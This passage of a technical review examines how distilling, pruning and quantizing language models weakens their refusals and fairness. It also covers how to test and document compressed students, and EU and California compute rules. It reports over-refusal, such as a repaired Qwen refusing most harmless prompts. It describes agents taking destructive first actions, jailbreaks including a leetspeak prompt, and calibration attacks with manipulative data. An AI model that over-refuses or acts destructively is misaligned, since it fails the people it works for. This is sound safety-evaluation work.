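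This isn't a fair comparison of distillation with quantization, because the models may have started from different stages of training. NVIDIA's paper gives Minitron's starting point as "Llama 3.1 8B", which is Meta's name for the base model, while the chat model is called "Llama 3.1 8B Instruct". If NVIDIA pruned the base model, Minitron didn't lose the chat model's refusals, because it never had them. von Rad and colleagues say they used instruction-tuned models unless otherwise stated, but they don't describe any chat training for Minitron. Minitron also trained on far more data, nearly 200 billion tokens, while the quantized models needed only some sample text.

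Another distilled model did much better on bias. Low-Rank Clone, which compresses the weights during distillation instead of cutting them first, made a smaller model from Qwen2.5 7B. The smaller model's score on BBQ, a bias benchmark, stayed at 83. It refused 81% of harmful requests, compared with 91% for the original, and its score on a set of competition math problems fell from 76 to 16.

The combined scores in the last three columns have serious problems:

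- **Safety** averages misuse, jailbreaks and over-refusal. Minitron's score of 86 hides most of its lost refusals, partly because it also refused fewer harmless prompts. The jailbreak results look unreliable. Of the 19 jailbreak scores, 13 are identical to two decimals to a misuse score elsewhere in the same table, which suggests copying errors. The automatic judge also agreed with a person on only 8 of 13 jailbreak answers.
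- **Fairness** fell to 68 for AWQ almost entirely because of a test that asks the model to predict people's incomes. The results table says that lower is better on this test, but the combined score treats higher as better. If the table is right, AWQ improved.
- **Privacy** counts disclosures of personal data as good results. The depth-pruned Minitron did become much worse at recognizing privacy-sensitive requests, scoring 33 instead of 76. But it disclosed data from a set of company emails less often, 4.5% of the time instead of 11%.

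The separate BBQ and misuse results are therefore more useful than these averages. The errors also weaken the paper's finding that a model's performance is a poor indicator of its safety, fairness or privacy, though Minitron's misuse score supports it.

Von Rad and colleagues also compressed two students that DeepSeek had trained on R1's answers. On grade-school math, the 8-billion-parameter R1-Distill model scored 71 originally, 70 after 4-bit quantization with AWQ, and 46 after Wanda removed half its weights. The 70-billion-parameter student lost much less from pruning, scoring 93, 92 and 86 in the same three conditions. Von Rad and colleagues did not report safety scores for these compressed students.

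### The sample text

Pruning and quantization methods use sample text, called calibration data, that affects which abilities survive. The pruning methods Wanda and SparseGPT use C4, a collection of web pages, by default. When von Rad and colleagues replaced it with math and science questions, Llama pruned with SparseGPT scored 55 instead of 37 on grade-school math. The same change was risky for quantization. With AWQ, it lowered Qwen's score on a common-sense test from 80 to 55 and barely improved its math.

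Pruning and quantizing can also use another model's outputs. Dhoka and colleagues calculated Block Influence on 126 examples that the unpruned model had written. *Q-resafe* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used conversations from UltraChat, a dataset written by ChatGPT.

Chen and colleagues tested three quantization methods that also train the model on the sample text. The original Llama 2 chat model had an attack success rate (ASR) of 0.3%. After 4-bit quantization, its ASR rose to between 17% and 42% with ten harmless UltraChat examples, and to between 71% and 85% with ten harmful or manipulative ones. These methods are closer to fine-tuning than to GPTQ or AWQ, so bad calibration text may not do as much damage with those two. For anyone who downloads a quantized model, it is still worth trying to find out what text its maker used.

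### Bias at lower precision

Rath and Maliakkal (2026), in *Quantization Undoes Alignment*, looked at individual BBQ questions as well as the total score. They used 12,148 questions that don't give enough information to choose between two people, so the right answer is always "unknown". Each model answered every question five times. The researchers then took the questions on which the original model never chose the stereotyped answer and counted how many got that answer at least once after quantization.

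| Model | 8 bits | 6 bits | 4 bits | 3 bits | Rise in perplexity at 4 bits | Rise in perplexity at 3 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.1% | 0.3% | 2.2% | 6.0% | 4% | 28% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.9% | 0.9% | 5.6% | 17.7% | 3% | 10% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.5% | 1.3% | 3.4% | 21.1% | 11% | 83% |

At 3 bits, the models began giving stereotyped answers to between 6% and 21% of the questions they had previously answered without bias. The averages imply that they usually gave the stereotyped answer in about nine of ten attempts at these questions. Perplexity predicted these changes poorly, since Mistral's rose least but it changed three times as many answers as Qwen.

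From full precision to 3 bits, the average share of "unknown" answers fell from 76% to 63%. Stereotyped answers rose from 17.5% to 24.2%, and the opposite answers, which make up the rest, rose by almost the same amount, from about 6% to 13%. The researchers conclude that quantized models fall back on stereotypes from pretraining, but the averages fit a simpler explanation at least as well, which is that the models guess more often in both directions. The extra guessing is still a fault, because a model that guesses which of two people committed a crime can do harm whichever one it names.

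Pruning increased stereotyping more clearly. In their other study, Rath and Maliakkal used Wanda to remove half of Mistral's weights. Its perplexity rose by only 3.5%, but stereotyped answers rose from 28% to 52%, well above the one-third that random guessing would give. The model changed its answers to 41% of the questions it had previously answered without bias.

They call this a paradox of smart pruning, because the method that best preserves language ability can hide the most bias. But it happened in only one of three models. After Wanda removed half their weights, Gemma and Phi gave stereotyped answers about as often as before, even though their perplexity rose by 47% and 28%. With 70% of the weights removed, the three models changed their answers to between 48% and 59% of the questions they had previously answered without bias. At that level, Gemma divided its answers almost equally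 among the three options, so it was probably guessing.

### Changes that averages hide

A compressed model can have the same refusal rate as the original and still refuse different requests, because compression can reverse close decisions. Suppose a model gives refusing a probability of 0.51 and answering 0.49, and always picks the likelier option. A tiny rounding error can make it answer instead. If the same error turns an answer into a refusal on another prompt, the refusal rate stays the same.

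*The Privacy and Security Risks of Edge LLM Optimization* (Li, Huang and colleagues, October 2026) reports how often compression changed whether a model refused a harmful request. The researchers sent 100 harmful prompts to six small models before and after compression, then counted the decisions that changed and the refusals that were lost. The difference between the two counts is the number of new refusals.

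| Model | 4 bits: refusals lost | 4 bits: refusals gained | 20% pruned: refusals lost | 20% pruned: refusals gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 5 | 16 | 14 | 10 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 4 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 10 | 12 | 10 | 12 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 4 | 4 | 7 | 2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2 | 4 | 4 | 7 |
| Mistral 7B | 9 | 9 | 7 | 5 |

After 4-bit quantization, the six models in Li and colleagues' study lost 34 refusals and gained 46. For this method, the results don't support the paper's conclusion that compression systematically weakens safeguards, but they do show that many decisions changed. Mistral's refusal rate stayed the same after quantization, yet it answered nine harmful prompts that it had previously refused.

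The exact counts are unreliable because the researchers treated any response containing words such as "sorry", "illegal" or "dangerous" as a refusal, so harmful instructions with a warning would count as safe. They also stopped each response after 64 tokens.

Larger studies found the same pattern in other tasks. Rath and Maliakkal cite Dutta and colleagues, who found that quantization switched 5% to 13.6% of answers from right to wrong or from wrong to right, while accuracy fell by less than 2%. They also cite Hua and colleagues, who found that up to 21% of responses switched between biased and unbiased while total bias scores hardly changed. Responses the model had been unsure about were 3 to 11 times more likely to switch. Developers can find such changes by comparing the original and compressed models' answers to each prompt.

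### When quality stays high and refusals disappear

Quantization sometimes sharply lowers a model's refusal rate without a similar drop in its scores on ordinary quality tests. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) compared 51 combinations of model and format, using six models with up to about 7 billion parameters. In nine of them, quality was within 2 points of the original or better, but the refusal rate had fallen by at least 10 points.

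Seven of those nine were among the 11 AWQ and GPTQ versions, which all used 4 bits. The worst was Llama 3.2 1B with GPTQ, whose refusal rate fell by 68 points while its quality score rose by 8. Refusal rates fell by 21 to 23 points for Llama 3.2 3B and by 12 to 16 for Mistral 7B. The quality score, BERTScore, measures how closely an answer's meaning matches a reference answer, so it is a poor measure of whether the model should have answered.

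These losses depend on more than the number of bits. Kadadekar also tested GGUF, a format popular for running models on personal computers. According to the AI judge, refusal rates changed by at most 2.7 points in the 4-bit GGUF versions but by more than 50 points in some AWQ and GPTQ versions. UniComp found almost no loss of refusals in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B with AWQ or GPTQ. Model size may explain part of the difference, but it can't be the only factor, given Mistral's loss. Because results vary this much, a developer needs to test the exact file that users will run.

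Measurements inside the model did little to help predict which versions would fail. The refusal direction, which Budathoki and colleagues also measured in their students, barely changed in any of the quantized models Kadadekar examined. Its similarity to the original was above 0.97 even in models that had lost many refusals.

Changes in the wording of refusals were a better warning sign. Models that had lost refusals tended to begin their remaining refusals in more varied ways. A score based on this change flagged all nine cases and a tenth borderline one, while rating about half of the compressed versions as low risk. Kadadekar designed and tested the score on the same models, so it may work less well on others. It can help decide which versions to test first, but all of them still need testing.

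### Training the quantized model to refuse again

*Q-resafe* repairs a quantized model's safety by using the original model as its teacher. Both models answer the same prompts, and training makes the quantized model more likely to give the original's answers and less likely to give its own. To save time, it updates only the weights that seem most important for safety. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) in percent for Llama 2 7B, which had an ASR of 0.3% before quantization.

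| Precision | Q-resafe | AWQ | LLM-QAT | AQLM | QLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 bits | 1.6 | 10.5 | 15.1 | 17.1 | 41.7 |
| 4 bits | 1.8 | 17.4 | 16.9 | 18.5 | 42.3 |
| 3 bits | 5.9 | 29.5 | 25.4 | 28.6 | 67.3 |
| 2 bits | 12.4 | 38.6 | 36.9 | 40.1 | 82.0 |

The repair removed most of the damage at 4 bits, but at 2 bits the model still answered about one harmful prompt in eight. The teacher's answers seem to matter more than the choice of weights. Training all the weights on the same kind of preference pairs gave an ASR of 1.5% to 2.4%, about the same as Q-resafe. Updating only selected weights mainly cut training time, from between 3.8 and 9.6 GPU hours to 1.2. Q-resafe's standard setting still updates 60% of the weights. When it updated only 20%, the ASR was 13.9%.

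Chen and colleagues report that the repaired models were about as useful as before. Their main results don't include a test of whether the models refuse harmless requests, so some of the safety gain could come from over-refusal.

### Adding safety to the quantization loss

Wee and colleagues try to prevent the damage during quantization. Their method uses two reference models, the finished chat model and the base model from which its developer made it. In simplified form, the loss is

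$$L = D_{\text{KL}}(p_{\text{chat}} \,\|\, p_Q) - \alpha\, D_{\text{KL}}(p_{\text{base}} \,\|\, p_Q)$$

where $p_Q$ is the quantized model's probability and $\alpha$ is 0.75. The first term pulls the quantized model toward the chat model. The second pushes it away from the base model, but only on the 500 tokens where the base and chat models differ most. If the base model would begin an answer with "First" and the chat model with "Sorry", both terms favor "Sorry". The method doesn't need any harmful prompts. It used 128 samples of Wikipedia text and took 26 minutes for a 7-billion-parameter model, compared with 22 for OSTQuant, the method it builds on.

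With 4-bit weights and activations, one of three models showed a clear gain on SafetyBench, a multiple-choice test of safety knowledge.

| Model | Original | OSTQuant | With the safety term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.6 | 57.5 | 60.1 |
| Llama 2 7B | 50.0 | 48.9 | 49.7 |
| Qwen2 7B | 69.4 | 66.5 | 66.8 |

The safety term recovered about half of what Llama 3.1 had lost but only a tenth of what Qwen2 had. Multiple-choice tests also don't measure whether a model would refuse a harmful request, so these results don't show that the method protects refusals, and they can't be compared with Q-resafe's.

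### Recovery after removing layers

Removing layers does more damage to very small models. Dhoka and colleagues removed between an eighth and a quarter of the layers from four chat models with 1.2 to 1.7 billion parameters. All four almost completely lost the ability to do math or call software tools. They refused 66% to 97% of unsafe prompts before the layers were removed, and 29% to 51% afterward. Recovery of a pruned model can bring back the original model's faults along with its refusals.

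The researchers repaired the pruned models by fine-tuning them with LoRA on the unpruned models' answers to prompts in six areas, including safety. They first discarded answers that failed automatic checks on skills such as math. With 1 million training tokens divided equally among the areas, the models regained at least 96% of their original safety scores, but only 15% to 38% of their math scores. Training on about 4.5 million tokens raised the math figures to between 29% and 58%.

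The safety score averages two abilities, refusing unsafe prompts and answering harmless ones, and this hid a large change in Qwen. The original Qwen refused 97% of unsafe prompts but also 51% of harmless ones. The repaired model trained on the equal mix of data refused 59% of harmless prompts, so it had copied its teacher's excessive caution. Another version, trained without safety examples, refused only 6% of harmless prompts and 50% of unsafe ones, but its safety score was still 99% of the original's.

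## Testing a finished student

Further training, a faulty teacher and compression can each weaken a student's refusals. The finished model's attack success rate (ASR) doesn't show which of them caused the problem, and the repairs differ. For example, adding safety examples may undo the effect of further training, while a model that lost its refusals during quantization may only need a different quantization method.

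### Five models and the same prompts

To separate the causes, a tester can send the same prompts to five models:

1. The teacher, in the exact version that wrote or scored the training data.
2. The starting model, which is the student before training.
3. A control student, trained in the same way on a neutral teacher's answers.
4. The trained student.
5. The compressed student, in the exact file that users will run.

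Suppose their ASRs are 3%, 4%, 10%, 18% and 23%. The numbers are invented.

| Comparison | Difference | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Control student and starting model | 10 − 4 = 6 points | Further training of this kind, whoever the teacher is |
| Trained student and control student | 18 − 10 = 8 points | This teacher's answers |
| Compressed student and trained student | 23 − 18 = 5 points | Compression |
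| Compressed student and starting model | 23 − 4 = 19 points | All three together |
| Trained student and teacher | 18 − 3 = 15 points | How far the student falls short of its teacher, for any reason |

In this example the teacher is the most cautious of the five models, yet training on its answers reduced the student's safety more than compression did. The developer should check whether a filter removed the teacher's refusals from the data. If the teacher's own attack success rate had been 40%, the student might have just copied its behavior.

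The control student is the hardest of the five to get right. König and colleagues kept a prompt only if the original and weakened teachers' answers both passed their filter, so both students trained on the same questions. Most developers have no undamaged copy of their teacher. They can use answers from a second teacher or from the starting model itself, but these should match the real teacher's answers in length and format. Otherwise the comparison also measures the effect of differences such as shorter answers, which made some agents more destructive in experiments by Dang and colleagues.

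A customer who didn't train the model usually has only the released file and perhaps the starting model. Comparing the two shows the total change but not what caused it, so the customer has to ask the developer for the control student's results.

### Test conditions

| Condition | What to run |
|---|---|
| Prompt format | The chat template, system instructions and sampling settings that users will get, plus plain text if the weights will be public |
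| Languages | The same harmful prompts in every language the product supports, with unusable answers counted separately |
| Over-refusal | Harmless prompts that sound dangerous |
| Agent tasks | Ambiguous tasks in an isolated test environment, where the agent can delete or send things but also has safer choices |
| Training seeds | At least three trained students and three control students, each trained with a different random seed |
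| Later fine-tuning | The whole test again after training on a few thousand harmless examples, if the weights will be public |

English results are a poor guide to other languages. When von Rad and colleagues quantized Llama 3.1 8B to 4 bits with GPTQ, its score on a knowledge test fell by 7 points in English, 11 in Arabic and less than 1 in Swahili. Compression can thus affect languages very differently, and the languages with the least training text don't always lose the most, though these scores don't measure refusal rates.

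For agent tasks, the tester should record the agent's first action and how each task ends, and should offer several safe choices. Both factors affected Dang and colleagues' results.

The fine-tuning test that exposed the difference between SafeLM's two students should also be run on the starting model. If both it and the student lose their refusals after a little math training, the student is no more fragile than the starting model was.

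### How many prompts

Many published tests use about 100 harmful prompts, which is enough to find a disaster but not a moderate change. If a model answers a share $\hat p$ of $n$ prompts, a common 95% interval for its true ASR, the Wilson interval, is

$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

with $z = 1.96$. One of the Llama students that König and colleagues tested answered 25 of 100 prompts, which gives an interval of 17.5% to 34.3%. With 1,000 prompts and the same ASR, it would be 22.4% to 27.8%.

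A perfect score also doesn't prove that the true ASR is zero. A model with a true ASR of $p$ refuses all of 100 independent prompts with probability $(1-p)^{100}$, which is about 5% when $p$ is 3%. A tester who sees no failures therefore can't rule out a true rate of nearly 3%. At that rate, a product that receives 10,000 such requests a day could give about 300 harmful answers a day.

Comparing two models takes more prompts than measuring one. To detect a difference between true rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ four times out of five (80% power), with a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no difference, each model needs about

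$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

| True ASRs | Prompts per model |
|---|---|
| 1% and 2% | 2,300 |
| 2% and 4% | 1,140 |
| 5% and 10% | 430 |
| 10% and 20% | 200 |
| 25% and 50% | 55 |

The same arithmetic applies to over-refusal. Von Rad and colleagues used 200 prompts from XSTest, a test of exaggerated caution. The original Llama scored 57%, and its compressed versions scored between 56.5% and 66.5%. With 200 prompts, two scores in that range must differ by almost 10 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation, so even the largest change, 9.5 points, is borderline.

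Testers can learn more from the same prompts by comparing the two models' answers on each one. Suppose a trained student answers 20 of 500 harmful prompts and its compressed version answers 32. If these are treated as two separate samples, a gap this large would arise by chance about 9% of the time. Suppose also that the compressed model answered 18 prompts the student refused and refused 6 the student answered. If compression had no overall effect, each of those 24 changes would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least this uneven would occur about 2% of the time. This calculation, called McNemar's test, ignores the 476 prompts on which the models agreed.

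Sampling ten responses to each of 100 prompts gives less information than sampling one response to each of 1,000 prompts, because a model that answers a prompt once will often answer it again. If the correlation between responses to the same prompt is 0.5, the 1,000 responses give about as much information as 180 independent ones. Testing ten languages, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, gives about a 40% chance of at least one false alarm if the tests are independent. A tester who finds a problem in one language should repeat that test with new prompts before looking for a cause.

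### What more seeds can show

Testing a student on more prompts gives a better estimate of how that student behaves, but doesn't show how another student trained with the same recipe would behave. Three runs by Dang and colleagues averaged 35.5% destructive first actions, but they differed so much that a standard 95% interval for the recipe's true average extends from 0% to 99%.

A developer releasing one particular model file can therefore spend most of the testing budget on prompts. To determine whether the teacher caused a fault, the developer needs several trained students and several controls. The developer also has to test the final file again on new prompts, because choosing the safest of several students on one set of prompts inflates its score.

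### Checking the judge

Automatic judges make it cheap to grade thousands of answers, but their mistakes can be larger than the differences a tester wants to find. If a judge catches a share $S$ of harmful answers and wrongly flags a share $F$ of safe ones, the ASR it reports is

$$\text{ASR}_{\text{reported}} = S\,p + F\,(1 - p)$$

where $p$ is the true ASR. Suppose a judge catches 90% of harmful answers and flags 5% of safe ones. A model with a true ASR of 2% then appears to have 6.7%, and one with 4% appears to have 8.4%. The second model is twice as unsafe, but the reported figures are close together, and telling them apart takes about 3,800 prompts per model instead of 1,140. A tester who knows $S$ and $F$ can estimate the true rate by subtracting $F$ from the reported ASR and dividing by $S - F$, although this doesn't recover the lost precision.

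Von Rad and colleagues compared two judges with human labels on 100 answers each. GPT-4o agreed with people 97% of the time, and a smaller classifier called Longformer agreed 91% of the time. Chance agreement inflates the second figure because one label was much more common than the other. Longformer's reported kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.71. This implies that random labels in the same proportions would have agreed about 69% of the time.

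GPT-4o's 97% is also weak evidence about refusals, because the answers in its check concerned stereotypes, truthfulness and ethics. Longformer judged the answers to harmful requests, with mixed results.

| Type of answer | Agreement with people |
|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 13 of 13 |
| Harmless requests that sound dangerous | 10 of 12 |
| Jailbreaks | 8 of 13 |

With so few answers, Longformer's true agreement could be between about 36% and 82% on jailbreaks, and as low as 77% on plain requests, where its measured agreement was 100%.

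Longformer's mistakes on jailbreaks tended to involve answers in an unusual form. One prompt told a model to list harmful pranks in "leetspeak", which replaces letters with digits and symbols. The model refused in leetspeak, and Longformer marked the refusal as harmful. It also marked as harmless some harmful answers that had no punctuation or were in JSON, a format for computer data. Jailbreaks often work by changing the form of an answer, so a judge's accuracy on ordinary answers doesn't show that it can judge answers to jailbreaks accurately.

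A judge can also make more mistakes on one model than on another. If compression makes a student's writing clumsier and the judge's false alarms rise from 5% to 8%, the student's measured ASR will rise from 6.7% to 9.6% even if its true ASR stays at 2%. People should therefore label answers from all five models without knowing which model wrote them. They can check every answer the judge flagged and a random sample of those it passed. If they find no harmful answers in a sample of 300, probably fewer than 1% of the answers the judge passed are harmful. König and colleagues used GPT-4.1 as their only judge and acknowledge that its results still need a human check.

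### The lineage record

The record of training data described earlier should become part of a lineage record for the whole model, so that anyone who later finds a fault can trace its source.

| Entry | What it should contain |
|---|---|
| Starting model | Exact version, and whether it was a base model or a finished chat model |
| Teachers | Exact versions or checkpoints, dates of use, any hidden instructions, and the models they were built from |
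| Each teacher's role | Writing text, supplying probabilities, grading answers or choosing problems |
| Data | Sources of prompts, each filter and how much it removed, and the number of refusals left in each language |
| Training | Loss, prompt format, which weights changed, and random seed |
| Compression | Method, number of bits, group size, sample text and any later repair |
| Tests | Prompts, full answers, judge version and human labels |

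The record should state what each teacher was built from, because subliminal learning depends mainly on the teacher and student sharing a starting model. For a commercial teacher, it should name the model that actually answered, since some services pass sensitive requests to another model. It should also include a hash of the released file, a short code that changes if the file is altered, so that customers can confirm the test results belong to the version they downloaded.

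Developers usually publish a model card, a short description of the model, with its weights. Their technical reports tend to be longer, but in several 2026 releases even these omit important parts of the model's lineage.

| Model | What the developer discloses | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | Most of the models that wrote its SFT data, by name | The "strong model" behind its office tasks, and the weights of its specialist teachers |
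| GLM-5 | Its own earlier versions as teachers in the last stage | The model that wrote its SFT answers |
| MiMo-V2-Flash | Its own specialist teachers | The share of synthetic text in the first 22 trillion tokens |
| Composer 2.5 | Its starting model, Kimi K2.5 | Kimi's own teachers |

Such gaps can make the five-model test impossible for outsiders, who can't test Nemotron's specialist teachers, for example.

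### Which computation counts in the European Union

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models, and stricter ones for models with "systemic risk". Both categories depend partly on training compute, the number of calculations used in training. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain which calculations to count. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

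Under the EU AI Act, a model that generates language normally counts as general-purpose if its training used more than $10^{23}$ operations. Law firm Mayer Brown's July update, *EU AI Act News* (2026), still gives this figure. Above $10^{25}$ operations, the law presumes systemic risk. The two thresholds treat the teacher model's computation differently.

| Computation | $10^{23}$ test | $10^{25}$ test |
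|---|---|---|
| Updating the student's weights | Counts | Counts |
| Generating synthetic data that stays private | Doesn't count | Counts, including discarded answers |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | Doesn't count | Doesn't count |
| Training the teacher | Doesn't count | Doesn't count |

For many language models, the Commission estimates training compute as $C \approx 6PD$, where $P$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. One of its example models has 3.8 billion parameters and was trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, which gives $7.5 \times 10^{22}$. A student of that size would normally fall below the first threshold, however large its teacher was. The Commission can still treat such a model as general-purpose if it is unusually capable for its compute, which is the goal of distillation.

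Synthetic data can push a student's total over the higher threshold. Suppose training a student takes $9.5 \times 10^{24}$ operations, and a teacher with 100 billion parameters writes 5 trillion tokens for it. Writing a token takes about two operations per parameter, so the teacher adds $10^{24}$ operations and brings the total to $1.05 \times 10^{25}$. If the developer made all that text public, the total would drop back below the threshold, although the student would be identical.

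### When the maker of a student becomes a provider

Many students begin as another company's model. The Commission treats a company that modifies such a model as a provider only if the change is significant, which normally means using more than a third of the original training compute. If the number of parameters stays the same, the company would have to train on more than a third as many tokens as the original developer did. For a model trained on 36 trillion tokens, that is more than 12 trillion. DeepSeek's distillation set has 4.3 billion tokens, about 0.01% of 36 trillion.

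If the company can't find out or estimate the original compute, the limit is a third of $10^{23}$, or a third of $10^{25}$ if the original model has systemic risk. Training a 70-billion-parameter student on one pass through DeepSeek's set takes about $1.8 \times 10^{21}$ operations, roughly a twentieth of the lower limit. Most companies that fine-tune an open model on a teacher's text will therefore not become providers under this test. They may still have duties for the product they build, such as telling people they are talking to an AI. That rule took effect in August, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026).

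Companies that cross the limit have to document only the modification and its new training data, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. If the original model has systemic risk, they must also assess and reduce that risk.

The Commission normally treats everything a provider does to its own model after the large pretraining run, including distillation and quantization, as part of the same model's lifecycle. A provider that releases a 4-bit version of its own model therefore has to keep the documentation up to date and, for a model with systemic risk, continue assessing that risk. A student that begins with its own large pretraining run would presumably count as a new model.

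Providers must publish a summary of their training content and adopt a copyright policy. They must also give companies that build on the model information about where its data came from and how they selected it. Providers of free, open-source models are exempt from this last documentation requirement unless the model has systemic risk. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). For models that were on the market before August 2025, providers have until August 2027 to comply.

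None of this is a standard release test. According to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the Commission had not yet requested technical standards for general-purpose models. The law requires providers to adversarially test models with systemic risk, but most small students are not in that category.

### Small students under California's SB 53

California's SB 53 applies to "frontier models", which it defines as broadly capable models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations. This total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The law has no rule for the compute used to train a teacher or generate synthetic data. A small student of a frontier model will therefore usually fall outside the law, even if it has learned some of its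 teacher's dangerous abilities.

The result may differ if the student was made from the frontier model's own weights, for example by pruning, because the original training run then counts. But the law applies only to developers who have themselves used, or intend to use, that much compute, so it would normally not cover an outside company that downloads a frontier model and fine-tunes it.

Frontier developers must publish a transparency report when they release a new model or a "substantially modified" version of an old one. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must explain how they decide what counts as substantial, so they partly decide whether a quantized version needs a new report. The report, which can be a model card, must list the model's languages, intended uses and restrictions, among other things, but need not include its teachers, data filters or refusal rates. The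 largest developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons.

The legislature acknowledged that smaller companies' models might one day pose catastrophic risks too, which could require another law. By January 1, 2027, the state must review the definition of a frontier model and recommend any changes, according to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*.
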